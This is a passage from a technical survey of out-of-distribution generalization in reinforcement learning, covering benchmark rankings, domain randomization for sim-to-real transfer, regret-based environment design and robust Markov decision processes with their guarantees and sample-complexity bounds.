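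In a second experiment, a single policy trained on four building types and then controlled 20 new buildings, where it outperformed the reactive controller in some of them. The new buildings again came from the held-out part of the dataset, apparently from the same four types. The benchmark also defines harder tests that would be OOD, such as training on retail stores and testing on warehouses.

The five benchmarks therefore differ in how often they test beyond the training range. In terms of the five mechanisms defined at the start, they compare as follows:

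| Benchmark | Component changed | Does the test range exceed the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | Transitions | Yes for extrapolation, no for interpolation |
| CausalWorld | Transitions (mass, friction), initial state (positions, goals, colours) | Yes when training uses A and the test uses B |
| RL-ViGen | Observation (camera), initial state (colours, weather, roads), transitions (moving lights, robot body) | Yes |
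| Robust-Gymnasium | Observation, transitions (including action noise), reward | Yes in post-training tests; usually no in in-training tests |
| Building2Building | Reward, transitions, available actuators, building type | No for new buildings of the same type; yes for new types, goals or actuators |

### Does the best method stay the best?

If one algorithm came out ahead under every kind of change, a single test would be enough to choose it. Wibowo and colleagues collected evidence that this does not happen. Some of the clearest comes from RL-ViGen's tasks for a simulated robot hand, where the success rates in percent were:

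| Method | Training | New colours (hard) | New camera view (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 9.9 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.6 | 23 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 22 |

PIE-G ranked first when the colours changed and fourth when the camera view changed. VRL3 had the best training score but could not do the task at all with new colours, yet it beat PIE-G with the new camera view. The rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse, so the colour test was almost no use for predicting how well a method would handle a new camera view.

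Wibowo and colleagues attribute such reversals to the component that changed, but their own tables only partly support this explanation. Moving backgrounds and lights count as a change in transitions, and new colours as a change in the initial state, yet PIE-G, SRM, SGQN and SVEA finished in the same order in both tests. In RL-ViGen's driving tasks, weather and road layout both belong to the initial state, but the ranking changed a great deal between them. DrQ was last of seven under mild weather changes and first on new roads, with a return of 16, while SVEA fell from first to fifth. The ranking seems to depend on which cues and skills a change disrupts, and these can differ considerably between two changes to the same component.

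Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment in the 30-by-30 grid task. DQN, A2C and PPO each trained for 250 episodes, after which one component changed and training continued for another 150. The average success rates over those 150 episodes, from five runs, were:

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.440 | 0.556 | 0.756 |
| Transitions | 0.804 | 0.585 | 0.458 |
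| Initial state | 0.553 | 0.724 | 0.593 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.807 |
| Reward | 0.747 | 0.626 | 0.679 |

DQN did best of the three algorithms when the obstacles started moving and worst when the agent's view shifted by one cell, while PPO did worst with the moving obstacles and best with the shifted view. Before the change, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. PPO therefore had more left to learn about the task itself, which may account for some of its later success. There were only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that several of the smaller differences are within the variation between them.

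This experiment measures adaptation more than zero-shot generalization. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate effect, the difference in success rate between the last episode before the change and the first one after it. But their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can shift it by at most 0.02. The immediate effects all lie between −0.020 and 0.004. The −0.020, for DQN from new starting positions, is the worst value possible and means that all five runs failed their first episode after the change.

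### Ranking algorithms for problems nobody has specified

*RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, August 2026) argues that every paper proposing an algorithm makes a claim about generalization, even if only implicitly. Few people care about a benchmark such as Atari for its own sake. They care whether an algorithm that does well on it will also do well on some other problem, usually one not named in the paper. This kind of generalization concerns the algorithm, which trains afresh on each new problem, whereas the benchmarks above mostly test whether a trained policy works in a changed environment.

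Vinitsky thinks the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results, so readers take the idea from a paper and ignore its results. This would explain why variants of PPO remain in heavy use after ten years. PPO has succeeded in games, robotics and language models, and that record persuades people more than any benchmark table. Other techniques have also become standard, usually by being part of a well-known success. Computer vision had an easier task because its main training datasets were interesting in themselves and resembled many other problems people cared about.

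As a remedy, Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. Fast simulators would make this practical, though even 50 training runs can be too few for a statistically sound comparison. Vinitsky concedes that the benchmarks would still be stand-ins for the unnamed problem, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that need many environment steps over those that use their time for network updates.

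The grid experiment shows how much such a ranking can depend on which changes are included. Averaged over all five changes, DQN comes first with 0.682, followed by A2C with 0.662 and PPO with 0.659. Without the moving obstacles, the order reverses, with PPO at 0.709, A2C at 0.682 and DQN at 0.652. Adding more benchmarks reduces the effect of each one, but someone still has to decide how many should involve moving obstacles. That decision is an assumption about future problems, and as the two-door example showed, it cannot be derived from the training results.

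Vinitsky's explanation of PPO's survival is harder to assess. The essay offers no data for it, and PPO might have lasted because it is easy to use or because its rivals are not much better. PPO's record is also the kind of weak evidence that Vinitsky criticizes, since people hear more about its successes than its failures.

The argument is strongest against papers that present an algorithm as good in general, and weaker when the target problem is known. Someone who wants to control the heating in Québec houses can sample simulated houses that match the local housing stock, hold some out, and rank algorithms by their results on the held-out houses. The ranking may not hold for warehouses, and real houses may differ from the simulated ones, but the claim being tested is explicit.

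## Domain randomization and the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

Developers usually train robots in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once and falls cause no damage. But no simulator matches a real robot exactly. Researchers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap, and they use the same term for the resulting drop in a policy's performance. Moving from simulator to robot usually changes both the transitions and the observations.

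The gap between simulation and reality is much wider for some tasks than for others. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering. Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot walked without further adjustment. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still. But a hammer shifts in the hand, so a small error in the simulated friction can teach the robot a grip that fails with a real hammer.

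### A new simulator for every episode

Domain randomization trains a policy in many slightly different simulators instead of one. The designer lists the parameters that might be wrong, such as masses, friction and camera angles, and chooses a range for each. At the start of every episode the program draws a value from each range, and the agent then trains as usual, for example with PPO. If ξ stands for the drawn values and ν for the distribution they come from, the objective is

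$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\,R(\pi,M_\xi).$$

This is the average training return of a contextual MDP whose contexts the designer invented. Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularized the method for images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. They reasoned that if the simulated pictures vary enough, the real world may look to the network like one more variation.

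### Turning the cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied domain randomization to a much harder task, manipulating a Rubik's Cube with one five-fingered robot hand. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, using PPO and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the moves by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top and rotating the top face by 90 degrees. The policy received a reward of 5 for each completed move and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

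Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months in an earlier project, so the team automated it. Automatic domain randomization starts with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw all the others at random.
2. Run the policy and record how many moves it completes.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

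By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s².

The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand, using the same scramble. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is about as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 43 moves, including 26 face rotations, and half of it took 22, including 15 rotations.

| How the ranges were set | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Half sequence | Full sequence |
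|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks of training | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatically, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. Most cubes need fewer than 26 rotations, so they would be easier than this one.

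The policies with the widest ranges also trained longest, so the table cannot separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training. A simpler task, turning a plain block to a target orientation up to 50 times in a row, gives a fairer comparison because two policies trained on it for the same time on the same hardware. The policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the robot, while the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated scores, both measured on the hand-set ranges, did not predict the fivefold difference on the robot.

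Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. They had not trained the policy on any of these disturbances, yet it completed several flips and rotations under each one. The team did not measure success rates, so these tests show that the policy could continue but not how reliably.

### Learning during the episode

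The policy could cope with unfamiliar conditions partly because it used an LSTM, a type of network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. The network's weights stay fixed on the real robot, but its internal state changes with what has just happened to the hand. If the cube slips more than expected, the policy can grip it more firmly.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly in a new environment. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over many episodes, while the agent adapts to its particular environment within each episode. RL², one of the methods in Packer and colleagues' comparison, does this fast adaptation in the network's memory. Another method, PEARL, uses recent experience to infer a description of the current task and gives it to the policy as an extra input. In the Rubik's Cube project, the adaptation emerged from training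 a policy with memory in varied simulators.

The researchers looked for this adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flips became slower and then sped up again. Abruptly changing the physics had a similar effect and caused more failures. After they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

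They also trained a small network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of an episode, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were barely better than chance, which is 50%. A few seconds later, more than 80% were correct. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

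This kind of adaptation also has limits. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, notes that meta-learning methods rely on training that covers the kinds of variation the robot will meet later.

### Why the average is not a guarantee

A policy can have a high average across simulators and still always fail in some of them, and the real robot may resemble one of those. The bound Majumdar and colleagues proved does not apply here, because the real robot is not a random draw from ν, a distribution the designer chose.

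The real world may also fall outside the simulated ranges, or differ in something that nobody thought to vary. Widening the ranges automatically does not solve this because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it adapts only the parameters that someone selected.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) addresses the problem for safety limits, such as a cap on the expected cost of collisions. It proves that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for how far the simulators' predictions differ from reality. Measuring that term would take real data, so the algorithm instead penalizes actions during training in proportion to how much the simulators' predictions of the outcome differ from one another. The policy is provably safe if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, and it stayed within the limits on two real robots. But if every simulator leaves out the same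 effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the penalty will be too small.

### A bound for domain randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, bound the policy's regret in the real environment, without using any real data. They make three main assumptions:

- The simulator has *M* possible settings, and one of them matches the real environment exactly.
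- Training finds the best possible policy with memory for the average over all *M* settings, each equally likely.
- In every setting, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average, if it acts suitably.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an episode of *H* steps, the regret is then

$$O\big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\big).$$

The total regret grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes.

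Chen and colleagues prove the bound by comparing the trained policy with one that explores to learn how its environment behaves, then acts on what it has learned. They construct such a policy and show that its regret is at most some number *C* in each of the *M* settings. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average regret is also at most *C*, and its regrets over all *M* settings add up to at most *MC*. Regret is never negative, so no single one can exceed *MC*. The real environment is one of the settings, so the bound applies to it.

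A policy without memory cannot use what it has seen to work out which setting it is in, so its worst-case regret can grow in proportion to *H*. If every pair of settings differs clearly in at least one state and action, the regret of a policy with memory grows only with powers of log *H*. Without such differences, every policy has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$ on some set of environments.

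The bound is informative only for very long episodes. If there are 100 settings, *D* = 10, and the constant hidden in the *O* is 1, the bound stays above *H*, the highest possible regret, until an episode has about 2.6 billion steps. The robot hand chose 12.5 actions a second, so an episode would have to last more than six years to reach that length.

The hand also violates the third assumption, because it cannot pick up a cube it has dropped. Chen and colleagues prove that without that assumption, the regret can be proportional to *H*. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) adds that all known bounds of this kind require at least a finite set of actions, whereas the actions in robot control are usually continuous.

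Friction and mass can take infinitely many values, so Chen and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for infinite sets of simulators. This version divides the main term by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment, and assumes that the policy's return changes smoothly nearby. If a draw has to fall in the correct tenth of the range for each of ten independent parameters, that probability is one in ten billion. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real environment's values, but once they do, widening them further weakens the bound.

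### Measuring instead of guessing

Real data can narrow the ranges. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) choose the distribution ν that makes recorded movements of the real system most likely. They prove that ν concentrates on the true parameter values as the recordings accumulate. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly and that the recordings suffice to identify the parameters.

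Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement and randomization on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality, with a pendulum twice as heavy and one and a half times as long as the engineer would have assumed. They trained SAC agents with different amounts of measurement and tested them on this second pendulum:

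| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Assumed values, no measurement | −771 |
| Wide ranges that include the true values, no measurement | −749 |
| Values estimated from 5 test runs | about −420 |
| Values estimated from 10 test runs | −344 |
| Values estimated from 50 test runs | −337 |

Ten runs closed nearly the whole gap, while wide randomization barely helped, even though its ranges included the true pendulum's parameters. Once measurements were available, varying the parameters by up to 50% around the estimates lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. The agents apparently had no memory, so they could not work out which pendulum they were controlling, an ability that Chen and colleagues' theory relies on. They may also have needed more training to handle the wide ranges. Rizvi and Tomar stress that only two parameters were unknown and that the simulator could match the test pendulum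 exactly. Randomization may help more when the simulator lacks something that no choice of mass and length can reproduce, such as the play in a gear.

Tests on real robots suggest that it helps to train on a somewhat wider range of conditions than the robot will face. *AffordSim* (2026) trained robot arms on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, then tested them with real bananas placed within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in 30% of trials when the training window was also 10 cm, in 50% when it was 20 cm and in 40% when it was 30 cm. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the models trained on wider windows also had more demonstrations. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, and varying everything worked best.

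According to He and Xu, developers still choose randomization ranges largely by trial and error. Training in simulation has transferred well to walking robots, but cloth, rope and other soft objects remain difficult, and adding more randomization is the least effective remedy for them. The evidence is also limited. Of the 185 claims about transfer that they graded, only 15 came from a well-controlled comparison that also reported how much the results varied, and they found no independent replication of any.

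### Choosing environments by regret

Another approach is to have a program search for environments that the agent handles badly. The obvious target is the environment with the lowest return, but a program building mazes can achieve that by walling off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, search for high regret instead. In an impossible maze even the best policy fails, so the regret is zero. The aim is to find

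$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',M_\theta)-R(\pi,M_\theta)\Big],$$

where θ describes an environment, such as the positions of the walls.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in every maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. A network called the adversary builds a maze. The agent the developer wants to train, called the protagonist, tries to solve it, and so does the second agent, the antagonist. The adversary and antagonist each receive the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of that. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions get higher returns, the easiest of these mazes give the adversary the most reward, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

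Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest worst-case regret any policy can have, under two assumptions. The first is that this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The second is that the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. The adversary and antagonist then act as a single opponent in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the result follows from the minimax theorem for such games.

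That regret may still be large. In the two-door example it is 1/2, which the agent gets by tossing a coin. The result also applies only to environments the adversary could have built.

Training may not reach the equilibrium because, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, several agents learning at once may not converge. They can cycle instead, like rock-paper-scissors players who keep switching to beat each other's last move. The antagonist may also be too weak. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero even when a solution exists, so the adversary gets no reward for building that maze.

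PAIRED nevertheless did better in practice than the alternatives. On a hand-designed labyrinth it had not trained on, it succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for an adversary that minimized return and 0% for domain randomization. On a harder maze, it succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 0% for the other two methods.

Later methods replaced the adversary network with a search. PLR⊥ draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them, and ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. These methods still need an estimate of regret. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents PATH, a method that moves from easier to harder environments and uses a common substitute for regret, the amount by which the agent's returns exceeded its critic's predictions. This substitute is zero if the agent always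 fails in an environment and its critic has learned to expect failure, even when the true regret is high.

### A test against the wrong goal

Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end ran past it when it was placed elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether minimizing worst-case regret would prevent such failures. Suppose the cheese is in the corner of a maze in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the rest, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce this mouse, which may fail completely once the cheese is usually elsewhere.

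If training instead brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of the levels. This bound assumes that the mouse sees the whole level, so that a single policy can be optimal in every level. When something important is hidden, as in the two-door example, the bound becomes 0.01 plus the unavoidable regret.

Experiments on three small grid tasks varied the share of training levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one. With domain randomization, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the tasks until this share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third. In one of those two tasks, which had cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. When a separate program calculated the best possible return for each level, agents trained with ACCEL learned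 the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

Such a program is rarely available outside small grids. The usual alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible. In the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, agents rarely did well by chance in the important levels, so this method underestimated regret in those levels. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization.

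Even when no training level separated the two goals, ACCEL could succeed if its edits could create such a level. The designer therefore has to let the edits move the cheese, and the reward has to be correct when the cheese moves.

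## Robust Markov decision processes: guarantees within a chosen set of changes

Methods that train neural networks to minimize worst-case regret usually have to estimate the worst case, because they cannot check every environment. For problems with a limited number of states and actions, a program can compute a worst case exactly using a robust MDP. The best policy in a robust MDP is the one with the highest worst-case return over an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition tables. This can be pictured as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the table that gives that policy the lowest return. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, three decades before the papers of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui. The simulation lemma bounds the loss of an existing policy, whereas a robust MDP uses the worst case to choose the policy.

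### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, and let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of next-state distributions available after action *a* in state *s*. Let *v(s)* be the highest discounted return that the agent can guarantee from *s*. It satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

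This is the ordinary equation for optimal values with a minimum added. A program can start with *v* = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. The agent then takes the maximizing action in each state, and its expected return from state *s* is at least *v(s)* in every environment in the set.

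Consider a delivery robot that can cross a bridge or take a long route. It earns 1 if it arrives and 0 if it does not. In training, the bridge succeeds with probability 0.95 and the long route with probability 0.90, so ordinary training selects the bridge. The designer worries that floods could lower the bridge's success rate by up to 0.10, and assumes that the long route will not change. The robust calculation compares the worst case of each action:

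$$v(\text{start})=\max\{0.85,\;0.90\}=0.90.$$

The robot takes the long route. This earns 0.05 less than the bridge would if nothing changes, and 0.05 more if the flood is as bad as the designer feared. The calculation doesn't include the probability of a flood. If the chance of a full flood is below 50% and the bridge is otherwise unaffected, the bridge is better on average.

Suppose a landslide lowers the long route's success rate to 0.70. The robot still takes that route, so it succeeds less often than the proved rate of 0.90. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply because the real environment is outside 𝒫. If the designer had included the landslide in 𝒫, the robot would have crossed the bridge, which has a guaranteed success rate of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the long route. It would also cross the bridge if each route could lose up to 0.10. In this example, the robust policy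 differs from the ordinary one only when the designer considers one route more changeable than the other.

### Why the worst cases have to be separate

The comparison between 0.85 and 0.70 used each route's own worst case, as if the flood and the landslide could happen together. If at most one of them can happen, the robot can do better by choosing its route at random, taking the bridge with probability 2/3. Its success rate is then about 0.867 under either disaster, compared with a worst case of 0.85 for always taking the bridge.

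A set is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state can depend on each other. The robust Bellman equation holds in both cases, but with an s-rectangular set the maximum is over action probabilities rather than single actions. With an sa-rectangular set, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

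The robust equation can underestimate the worst-case success rate when the adversary's choices in different states depend on each other. Suppose a route crosses a bridge and later takes a ferry, each with a success rate of 0.95. High water lowers the bridge's rate to 0.85, and low water lowers the ferry's rate to 0.85. The water cannot be high and low on the same trip, so the route's true worst case is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. The robust equation treats the two crossings separately and gives 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. This is still a valid guarantee, because treating the crossings separately only enlarges the set of possible changes, which cannot raise the worst case. But it would make the robot prefer another route whose success rate is always 0.75, even though that route is worse at every water level.

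Many physical changes link states in this way. A robot's mass or joint friction affects the transitions from every state, so the simulators used in domain randomization do not form a rectangular set. A designer can enlarge the set until it is rectangular, which makes the resulting policy more cautious, or keep the link between states and no longer rely on the robust Bellman equation.

When the allowed changes in different states are linked, even evaluating one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a network can visit every node exactly once and end where it started. The proof links the states by allowing only transition tables in which the probabilities of entering each node, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. Only the starting node has a reward, so the worst case keeps the agent away from it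 for as long as possible. The return can fall to a certain minimum only if a full tour exists, so a method for computing the worst case would also solve the tour problem, for which no fast general method is known.

Grand-Clément (2024) showed in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of equation works in general only for s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. For other sets, no robust update shrinks the error in every round (*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

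### Total variation, KL and Wasserstein sets

Designers usually define the set by taking the estimated distribution over next states and including every distribution within some distance of it, called the radius, rather than listing environments one by one. Learning with such a set is called distributionally robust reinforcement learning. The choice of distance measure determines which changes the guarantee leaves out.

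A total variation set with radius 0.10 lets the adversary move up to 0.10 of probability from any outcome to any other, including outcomes that never occurred in training. In the worst case, the bridge's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the long route's from 0.90 to 0.80. The set excludes larger changes even if they affect only one transition, such as a wall replacing an open cell. Total variation also ignores the distance between outcomes, so landing one centimetre off target counts as much as landing a metre off.

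A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set contains the distributions *p* for which

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')}\le\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the estimate. A radius of 0.07 again lowers the bridge to about 0.85, but it lowers the long route to about 0.77. If *p* gives any probability to an outcome that $p_0$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. A route that never fails under $p_0$ therefore never fails anywhere in the set, whatever the radius. This is a serious omission for OOD problems, where the new danger may be one that training did not contain.

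KL sets remain popular because the adversary's problem has a simple solution. Instead of searching over all distributions, a program searches for one number λ:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution re-weights the original, making low-value outcomes more likely. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2023 method by Gadot, Mannor and colleagues that uses this fact. The method draws next states from the ordinary simulator, selects among them using the adversary's weights, and can train any standard algorithm on the selected states.

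The Wasserstein distance measures the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, illustrate it with objects whose lengths are spread evenly over 0 to 1 metre, 1 to 2 metres or 2 to 3 metres. The first group is at a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the second and 2 from the third, but its total variation distance from both is 1 and its KL divergence from both is infinite. A Wasserstein set can therefore include objects slightly longer than any in training while excluding much longer ones. But someone has to define the distance between environments, and a poor definition can exclude environments the set should include. If distance means difference in pixels, a repainted mug is farther from the original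 than a mug with a slightly narrower opening.

### Where the radius comes from

The designer can use data to choose a radius that accounts for estimation error in the environment where the data was collected. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge 1,000 times and succeeded 950 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success rate in that environment is at least 0.911 with 95% confidence, so the designer can include success rates down to 0.911 in the set. In general, if the set contains the true transition table with probability 95%, then the true return is at least the computed worst-case return with at least that probability.

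With 100,000 crossings and the same success rate, the margin shrinks from 0.039 to 0.004. This radius covers sampling error, the difference between the estimate and the environment that produced the data, but it does not cover next winter's flood. The designer has to use knowledge of rivers to pick a radius that covers the flood, and more crossings in dry weather do not help with that choice.

### How many samples robust learning needs

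Separate theoretical work takes the radius as given and studies how much data the learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible worst-case return. The learner can usually query a simulator of the training environment at any state and action, as in the work of Malik and colleagues.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues improved the bounds for KL sets and collected the bounds for other sets (*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, 2026). The figures in the table come from these bounds with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the highest possible return. For the KL set, the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_{\min}$, is 0.05. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

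| Uncertainty set | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 1 million |
| Total variation | 100,000 |
| Chi-squared (based on squared relative changes) | Between 11 and 33 million |
| KL | Between 11 and 39 million |

Robustness can thus decrease or increase the number of samples needed for learning. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it can decrease the number when changes are measured by total variation. One possible explanation is that the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step. Any advantage the agent gains then lasts about ten steps instead of a hundred, so the learner has less of the future to estimate. A radius of 0.1 allows different changes in each row of the table, so the table does not show which kind of robustness gives the most protection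 for the samples it requires.

The bounds for KL sets have improved greatly. Early ones contained a factor of $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about 10^43 at γ = 0.99. The best bound before Wang and colleagues' came from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It would give about 2 billion in the table's example. Wang and colleagues' bound falls to the ordinary rate for very small radii.

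At very large radii, the learner needs very few samples. Once δ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, about 3 in this example, the adversary can make any possible outcome certain. The learner then only has to discover which next states are possible, which takes on the order of $1/p_{\min}$, or 20, samples per state and action. But the resulting policy is optimized for the worst path that could occur. In the delivery example, both routes fail with certainty in the worst case, so both have a guaranteed return of 0 and the guarantee gives no basis for choosing between them.

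Other recent work replaces discounted return with the average reward per step over unlimited time. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approximates the average reward well in every environment in the set, the worst-case discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approximates the worst-case average reward equally well. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses reductions of this kind to reach the best possible rate for total variation sets. It assumes sa-rectangularity and a simulator that can start from any state, and it leaves open how much data an agent needs if it must explore for itself.

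### Where the proof breaks with neural networks

The guarantee depends on finding the exact minimum in every state. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), computing these minima can be prohibitive in practice even for rectangular sets. Deep learning methods therefore often train a second network as the adversary, or adjust an environment step by step until the agent does worse. Both may stop at a bad environment that is not the worst one, and so overestimate the agent's worst-case performance. If the search finds a flood that lowers the value of crossing the bridge to 0.91 but misses one that lowers it to 0.85, the robot crosses the bridge and its designer wrongly believes that 0.91 is guaranteed.

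When the values are stored in a table, one can check how close they are to the correct ones. If another round of updates changes no entry by more than 0.01, then with γ = 0.99 every value is within 1 of the correct one. The check has to cover every state, which is impossible in practice for a network that takes camera images as input, because there are far too many possible images. The network's errors may also be largest in states that were absent from training, which is where an adversary would want to send the agent.

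A penalty is a common substitute for the uncertainty set. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) lets the adversary change the data by any amount but applies a penalty proportional to the size of the change. In a test with Q-learning on a pole balanced on a cart, the robust agent matched the ordinary one in easier environments and did much better in harder ones. It also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the disturbances made it explore more. The penalty makes the adversary's search easier, but the designer has to choose the penalty's weight instead of the set's radius, and the weight is no easier to derive from training data.

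The radius must be large enough to include the change that happens, but if it is too large, the agent avoids useful actions. Nobody knows the right radius, so practitioners tune it on test environments, and the result is an experimental finding about those environments. Gu and colleagues found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms on their benchmark.

### Generating mugs that are hard to grasp

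Ren and Majumdar's method, DRAGEN, adapts the approach to environments too complex to describe with a few parameters, such as photographs and 3D objects. Its uncertainty set contains distributions over whole environments instead of next states. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in every environment in the dataset and record its cost.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each environment into a short list of numbers *z* and reconstructs it from them. A second network learns to predict the policy's cost from *z*.
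3. Starting from the numbers $z_0$ of an existing environment, change them gradually to increase the predicted cost minus a penalty, $\tilde C(z)-\lambda\|z-z_0\|$. Stop when the predicted cost has risen by 20% of its range.
4. Reconstruct the new environments, add them to the dataset and train the policy further.

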